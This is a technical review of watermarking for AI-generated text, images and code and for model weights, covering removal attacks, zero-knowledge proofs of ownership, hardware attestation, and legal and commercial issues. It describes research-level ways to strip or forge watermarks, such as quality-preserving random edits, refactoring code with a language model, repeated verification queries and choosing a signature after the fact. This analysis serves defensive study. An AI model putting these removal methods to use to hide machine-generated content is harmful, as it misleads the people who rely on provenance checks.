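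Actual use also favours the family of watermarks that failed. Google's SynthID adjusts token probabilities during generation, and Liu and colleagues found in 2025 that it was the only text watermark a major provider had deployed. According to Zhao and colleagues, it is also the only one whose quality tests approached production scale, with human raters judging grammar, relevance, correctness and helpfulness. REMARK-LLM still has advantages, since it carries longer signatures than most text watermarks and suits an operator who cannot change the underlying model, but the evidence does not show that it is better in every respect.

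### When a strong watermark is impossible

All three families face a more general limit. *Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang, Edelman and colleagues, 2023), from a Harvard-led team, proved that under two assumptions an attacker with limited computing power can remove any watermark without noticeably harming quality.

The attack assumes that the attacker can judge whether an answer is as good as the original. It also assumes that the attacker can make small random changes that have a reasonable chance of preserving quality, and that enough of these changes can reach almost any good answer. The attacker changes a few words, keeps the new version if it is good enough, and repeats. A detector with few false alarms must treat most good answers as unmarked, so after enough changes the attacker will probably end up with one of those. The attacker does not need to know the secret key or even which watermarking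 method was used.

The team tested the attack on LLaMA-2-7B with three watermarks, using a small open model to suggest changes. The average z-score fell from 6.2 to 1.6 for KGW and from 3.5 to 0.7 for a version of EXP. In the successful attacks, GPT-4 preferred the original text by less than 0.1 on a scale from −1 to 1.

The second assumption is easier to dispute. Some tasks may have a few good answers with no path of small edits between them. The Harvard team replies that watermarking requires a choice among good answers, so the answer to a question with only one right answer can't be watermarked.

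Koushanfar's papers assume an attacker who wants to preserve the meaning of the marked text, whereas the Harvard attack preserves only its quality. That difference matters to someone stealing a particular report, but a student may be happy with any essay that would earn the same grade. The proof does not rule out weak watermarks, which resist only specified changes. These can still catch people who copy and paste, and they make large-scale misuse harder.

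### The survey's open problems in 2025 and 2026

Zhang and Koushanfar ended their survey by listing what watermarking needs: resistance to new attacks, ways to trace individual users, marks that work across mixed media, standards fit for legal evidence, and explainable verification. Later work has mostly defined these problems more precisely.

Phan and colleagues point out that researchers usually test one attack at a time, while real text may be translated, summarised and rewritten in turn. They want tests of whole sequences, since a watermark that survives each step alone may not survive all of them together.

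The risk of a false match grows with the number of users a company wants to trace, so Phan and colleagues ask developers to report false alarms for the full number of keys in use. Tracing also poses a privacy risk that the survey barely considers. Zhao and colleagues describe a company hiding a user's identity in an image, which the user then posts from an anonymous account. Anyone with the detector could link the account to the user.

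For images and video, *All in One* (2026), which cites FaceSigns, proposes a single watermark to detect a deepfake, locate the altered area and trace the source. Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy synthetic visual media*, are more cautious about relying on any one signal. A video may combine real footage with a generated scene and a replaced soundtrack, and a valid mark on one part cannot show that the whole video is true. They also found that watermarks and similar signals often fail when people edit or share content in ways the designers did not plan for.

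Legal use requires more than a low false-alarm rate. Phan and colleagues imagine a million documents, 0.1% of them watermarked. A detector that catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest would produce about 900 correct matches and 999 false ones, so only 47.4% of its matches would be right. Zhao and colleagues add that with many existing schemes, a dishonest company could take someone else's work and invent a key that makes the work appear to carry the company's watermark. They suggest that companies publish a cryptographic commitment to their key in advance, so that none can later choose a key to match a disputed work.

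The survey expressed the hope that explainable verification would give insight into how a detector reaches its decision. Phan and colleagues make a more modest and probably more useful proposal. They want detectors to report their score, threshold, expected false-alarm rate and known weaknesses, and users to treat a match as one piece of evidence. Jia and colleagues similarly want separate answers on where an image came from, whether it is truthful and whether its use was authorised.

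### Legal duties and commercial incentives

Governments have begun to require marking without settling these technical questions. Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to ensure that generated content is "marked in a machine-readable format". Zhao and colleagues note that the Act's recitals mention watermarks and cryptographic methods as possible techniques, and that the Act leaves the practical details to European Commission guidelines. California's AI Transparency Act requires hidden disclosures in generated images, video and audio, but not in text.

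Liu and colleagues argue that incentives hold back text watermarking more than algorithms do. A company that marks its text may lose customers to one that does not. It must also decide who can use the detector. Open access helps attackers test their edits and forge marks, but restricted access is costly and raises questions of fairness. A simple "AI-generated" label can also penalise people, especially non-native speakers, who wrote much of a text themselves and used a model to polish it.

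They do not oppose regulation but doubt it will be enough, because laws stop at borders and people can run open models on their own computers. Requiring every provider in a large market to mark its output would presumably reduce the fear of losing customers, though people could still use foreign services or open models.

They prefer to start where someone already wants the mark. A teacher could hide an instruction in an assignment that makes a chatbot's answer carry a detectable pattern. A model company could use watermarks to keep its own output out of future training data. Text watermarks can also persist in a student model trained on the marked text, so companies could use them to detect distillation, which a mark in the weights cannot do. Phan and colleagues caution that an attacker who distils with the watermark in mind can weaken this signal, and that detecting it may require many outputs.

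## Proving a watermark without revealing it, 2025 and 2026

To win a dispute over a copied model or a piece of generated code, an owner has to convince someone else that the watermark is there. The simplest way is to hand over the signature and the means of reading it, but anyone who sees them could remove the mark or put it on other work. Jandali and colleagues stress this problem in their September 2025 overview and propose using zero-knowledge proofs to solve it. Koushanfar's group first tried such proofs in 2023, on watermarks in models.

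### Turning a watermark check into a proof

A zero-knowledge proof has a prover, here the owner, and a verifier, such as an expert witness. They agree on a calculation C, with a public input x and a public result y. The prover also has a secret input w and wants to show that y = C(x, w). A valid proof convinces the verifier that the prover knows a w that satisfies this equation, and reveals nothing else about w.

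*ZKROWNN* (Sheybani, Ghodsi and colleagues, 2023) turned the DeepSigns check into such a calculation. The suspect model's weights and the permitted share of wrong bits are public. The key images, the table of random numbers and the signature stay secret. The calculation repeats the DeepSigns steps and returns 1 if few enough bits are wrong.

Proof software needs the computation to be written as a circuit, a long list of additions and multiplications on whole numbers. Sheybani and colleagues therefore scaled up the decimals, dropped any digits left after the decimal point, and replaced the sigmoid function with a polynomial that begins 0.5 + 0.216x − 0.0082x³. A trusted party then runs a one-time setup that produces one key for making proofs and another for checking them.

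Jandali and colleagues tested two small networks, each with a 32-bit signature in its first hidden layer. For the MNIST network, the owner needed 45 seconds to make the proof and the verifier needed 29 milliseconds to check it. For the CIFAR-10 network, the times were 11 seconds and 1 millisecond. Both proofs were about 128 bytes long, and the owner has to make each one only once. They think the same components could work for large language models, but they give no measurements at that scale.

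A proof can't be more reliable than the watermark it checks. If a thief reorders the neurons in a layer, which defeats DeepSigns, the true owner can't prove that the watermark is there. Sheybani and colleagues also assume that the prover follows the rules. A dishonest prover could pick any images and any table, run them through a stranger's model, and call the resulting bits the signature.

### Tying models to approved hardware

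Jandali and colleagues also propose binding models to particular devices, so that the hardware enforces the owner's terms. Their example is *DeepAttest* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2019), a system built for neural networks with millions of weights. It puts a device-specific fingerprint in the weights and checks it inside a trusted execution environment, a protected part of the processor that other software on the device cannot tamper with. A model without the fingerprint won't run. Chen and colleagues wanted to protect companies that sell AI hardware from people who use it in unapproved ways.

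*AttestLLM* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) extended the idea to language models with 1 to 15 billion weights. These models are too large to check in full each time, so the protected part of the processor checks a few randomly chosen layers after every 100 tokens and blocks the model if a single watermark bit is wrong. If someone has altered 4 of a model's 36 layers and each check covers 4, one check misses all the altered layers with probability C(32,4) / C(36,4), or about 0.61. Ten checks in a row miss them with probability 0.61¹⁰, or about 0.7%. The checks added 8% to 9% to the time per token on average, whereas running the whole model inside the protected area added more than 470%.

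Unmarked models matched between 56% and 81% of the signature bits in these tests, more than the 50% expected by chance. None was mistaken for a marked model because the test required a perfect match, but a lower threshold would have needed a different calculation of the false-alarm rate. Zhang and colleagues also assume that the device's operating system is trustworthy, which is reasonable if the attacker is a careless reseller but less so if the attacker is a skilled buyer.

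The overview describes this kind of binding as a way to prevent unauthorised copies even if the model or its keys leak, which seems too strong. DeepAttest and AttestLLM control which models can run on a protected device, but neither stops anyone from running a copied model on an ordinary computer without such a check. Jandali and colleagues also suggest distributing encrypted models that only certified servers can decrypt. This would address copying more directly, but it would not help with models that a company releases openly.

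### RoSeMary and the small space in code

The group's main recent work on confidential proof concerns generated code. A writer can usually replace a word in an essay with a synonym, but replacing "for" in a program will probably break it. Few good watermarks fit in a short function, so an owner who reveals one in a dispute may not find another for the same code. *Robust Zero Knowledge Verifiable Watermarking of Code LLMs with ML/Crypto Co-Design* (Zhang, Javidnia and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) presents RoSeMary, a system meant to let the owner keep using the same mark.

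RoSeMary hides a four-bit signature in each function after the language model has written it. An encoder based on CodeT5, an open model trained on code, combines the function with the signature. One small network then chooses between ways of writing the same code, such as "i = i + 1" or "i += 1", a "for" loop or a "while" loop, and nested or merged conditions. Another chooses a new name for a variable. To read the mark, the same encoder turns the code into 768 numbers, and a small decoder converts these into four bits.

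The researchers trained the networks together on a weighted sum of three losses:

L = L_f + L_d + 0.05 L_r

- L_f, the functionality loss, keeps the encoder's numerical description of the marked code close to what the system predicts from the original. Editing code involves abrupt choices that training cannot adjust directly, so a further network imitates the effect of the edits.
- L_d, the detectability loss, penalises wrong bits in the signature read from the marked code.
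- L_r, the robustness loss, penalises wrong bits after further changes. The researchers produce these by adding random noise to the probabilities of the various edits.

None of these losses involves running the program. RoSeMary mostly relies on its restricted list of edits to keep code working, and the researchers check the result with unit tests. They compared it with KGW, with REMARK-LLM retrained on code, and with two systems designed for code. SWEET is a version of KGW that marks only the tokens where the model has a real choice, and SrcMarker makes edits like RoSeMary's but uses a smaller network trained from scratch. These are the results on HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems:

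| Method | Programs that still pass their tests | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| KGW | 42.62% | 0.82 |
| REMARK-LLM | 0% | 0.97 |
| SWEET | 82.53% | 0.87 |
| SrcMarker | 95.12% | 0.90 |
| RoSeMary | 95.12% | 0.97 |

REMARK-LLM broke every program because it rewrote code as freely as prose. RoSeMary kept as many programs working as SrcMarker and detected watermarks better, but it needed both syntax changes and renaming to do so. On MBPP, another set of problems, its AUROC was 0.97 with both, 0.81 with syntax changes alone and 0.73 with renaming alone.

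Unit tests miss some of the damage. In one of the paper's examples, RoSeMary renames a variable from "word" to "dates", although the variable still holds a word. It also renames the function from "get_closest_vowel" to "getClosestVowel", which would break any other file that calls the function by its old name.

### What the owner proves

In a dispute, an arbitrator runs the encoder on the suspect code and publishes the 768 numbers and the share of wrong bits the check will allow. The owner confirms that the numbers are right and supplies the signature as a secret input. The setup fixes the decoder inside the circuit so that the owner cannot swap it later. The circuit reads four bits from the numbers and accepts the proof only if no more than the allowed share differ from the signature.

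Making the proof took 7.15 seconds and about 2.6 gigabytes of memory, and the owner needs to do it once per disputed item. Checking it took about 119 milliseconds. The 2025 overview describes both steps as taking less than a second, which is true only of checking. The proof is 17 kilobytes, and the key for checking it is 577 kilobytes.

Most of this efficiency comes from leaving the large encoder out of the circuit. Zhang and colleagues also replaced a standard step in the decoder with the formula x² + x, which needs only multiplication and addition, and merged the decoding and bit-comparison circuits so that the verifier checks one proof instead of two. Signatures of 8 or 16 bits took no longer to check than those of 4. Cryptographic overhead is therefore no reason to limit signatures to 4 bits, although the paper does not show that short functions can carry more.

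### How much four bits can show

Zhang and colleagues calculate an average z-score of 1.92 for a single function and call this significant at the 5% level, for which the threshold is 1.645. But the z-score relies on a normal distribution, which is a poor approximation for only four bits. The exact chance that an unmarked function matches all four bits is 1 in 16, or 6.25%, so one function cannot reach the 5% level.

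The same arithmetic limits the AUROC. Even with a perfect decoder, an unmarked function would tie with a marked one 1 time in 16. A tie counts as half, so the best possible score is about 1 − 1/32, or 0.97. RoSeMary has reached that limit, so a better decoder would barely improve its results without a longer signature.

Five functions give much stronger evidence. Together they carry 20 bits, and an unmarked file has a 1 in 1,048,576 chance of matching all 20. One string matches the signature exactly and 20 differ from it by one bit, so the chance of at least 19 matches is 21 / 2²⁰, or about 1 in 50,000. Zhang and colleagues give 1.8 × 10⁻⁵, or about 1 in 56,000. They label this a one-tailed probability, but it is the two-tailed value for their z-score of 4.29. It happens to be close to the exact figure for at least 19 matches.

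These figures assume that the functions are independent, which is doubtful for code by one programmer. RoSeMary's signal lies partly in naming style and the choice of loop, and people tend to be consistent about both. A programmer whose habits happen to produce the owner's four bits in one function might well produce them in the next four functions too.

Deliberate rewriting weakens the evidence further. RoSeMary's AUROC stayed above 0.93 when an attacker renamed half the variables. When the researchers had a language model refactor the code, reorganising it without changing what it does, the AUROC fell to 0.73 for Python, 0.72 for C++ and 0.64 for Java. They used Qwen2.5-Coder-32B for Python and the smaller DeepSeek-Coder-7B for the other two. Both are well behind current models, so an attacker today could probably make the watermark even harder to detect.

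For the C++ and Java attacks, the researchers counted a function as marked if at least three of its four bits matched. The detector caught 66% of marked C++ functions and 54% of marked Java ones. It also wrongly flagged 30% of unmarked functions in each language, about the 5 in 16 that chance alone predicts. If half the functions in a dispute carried the mark, about 64% of the Java matches would be correct.

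Jandali and colleagues write that RoSeMary allows misuse to be "detected and proven without ambiguity". The cryptography can remove doubt about whether the owner did the calculation correctly, but the result is still a statistical match, which is often weak after refactoring.

### A signature chosen after the fact

RoSeMary's published algorithm has a more basic problem, which the paper does not discuss. The algorithm proves that the owner knows a signature M close enough to the bits the decoder reads from the code. Such a signature always exists, because the decoder returns four bits for any function, marked or not. If the decoder reads 1011 from a stranger's code, an owner who wants to claim that code can enter 1011 as the secret signature and obtain a valid proof. The algorithm does not appear to require M to be the signature the owner used before the dispute.

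Several functions would not help if the owner could enter a different signature for each one. Zhang and colleagues consider forgery only by a user who has neither the decoder nor the signature. They correctly guarantee that nobody can pass without a qualifying signature, but this does not protect against an owner who can work one out from the disputed code.

The advance commitment that Zhao and colleagues suggest for content watermarks would close this gap. Before releasing any marked code, the owner would publish and time-stamp

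c = H(M, r)

where H is a cryptographic hash, a function that is easy to calculate but impractical to reverse, and r is a long random number. The circuit would take c as an extra public input and check that the secret M and r produce it. The random number is essential here, because anyone could hash all 16 four-bit signatures and see which one gave c. The register would also have to record the decoder and limit each owner to one signature per product, or a dishonest owner could register all 16. Even then, an honest owner's signature would match 1 in 16 unrelated functions, so the claim would still need several functions or a longer signature.

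Researchers at Koushanfar's university have applied this remedy to chip layouts. In *Kerckhoffs-Compliant Watermarking for Physical Design IP Protection*, Kahng and Liu (2026) accept a claim only if the owner's key matches a time-stamped commitment registered before the layout's release. They require this to prevent "retrospective key selection".

An experiment on images shows how easily a claimant can succeed without such a rule. *PP-Mark* (Ko and Kim, 2026) derives each image's watermark from a public value called a binding, which the image's producer makes by hashing a secret key together with details such as the prompt and the model. In one test, an attacker with a stolen metadata-signing key tried 10,000 invented bindings on each of 100 images. When the verifier checked only the metadata signature and the watermark score, the attacker found at least one passing binding for every image.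 No invented binding passed the full check, which also requires a zero-knowledge proof that the binding comes from the secret key. Ko and Kim's security argument assumes that the verifier fixes the expected binding independently of the disputed image, which serves the same purpose as registering a signature.

PP-Mark needs more computing resources than RoSeMary. Ko and Kim estimate 17 seconds to issue a proof and 4 seconds to check it, and the proof takes up 2.81 megabytes. Changing even one pixel of the image invalidates the proof. Using the watermark score alone, the detector still identified 94 of 100 images after heavy JPEG compression, but an attacker with full access to the detector could fool it 76% of the time. An owner of RoSeMary-marked code can make a new proof for an edited version if enough of the mark survives. Ko and Kim acknowledge that an ordinary digital signature is simpler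 and sufficient when people trust the producer and only want to know whether an image has changed.

### Repeated queries and spoofing

Zero-knowledge proofs hide the signature but still reveal whether the code passed. An attacker could change a few lines, ask for verification, and repeat until the code failed. Zhang and colleagues say that such attacks typically take tens to hundreds of requests with similar content. They leave the defence to whoever runs the verification service, who could identify its users, limit their requests and look for suspicious patterns. That may work for a court-appointed arbitrator with a few cases a year, but a public service would be much harder to protect.

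The owner also has to cooperate, because only the owner can supply the signature. This suits a company that wants to claim its code, but a company whose model had written something harmful could refuse or enter the wrong signature. A registered commitment would expose the wrong signature, but it would not help the company show that code was not its own, because RoSeMary's final circuit can prove only a match. *PVMark* (Duan, Xiang and Zhang, 2025) comes closer to what an outside investigator would need. It lets a company prove, without revealing the detection key, that it ran its text-watermark detector correctly.

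Zhang and colleagues also rely on access control against spoofing, where someone alters marked code, perhaps by adding a security flaw, but keeps enough of the watermark for the owner to seem responsible. Limiting requests makes it harder to test which changes preserve the mark, but an attacker who makes one small change may not need to test it. *DHMark* (2026) proposes a publicly verifiable watermark for text and deliberately makes a narrower claim. A match means that the text contains evidence the issuer authorised, but someone may have changed the rest.
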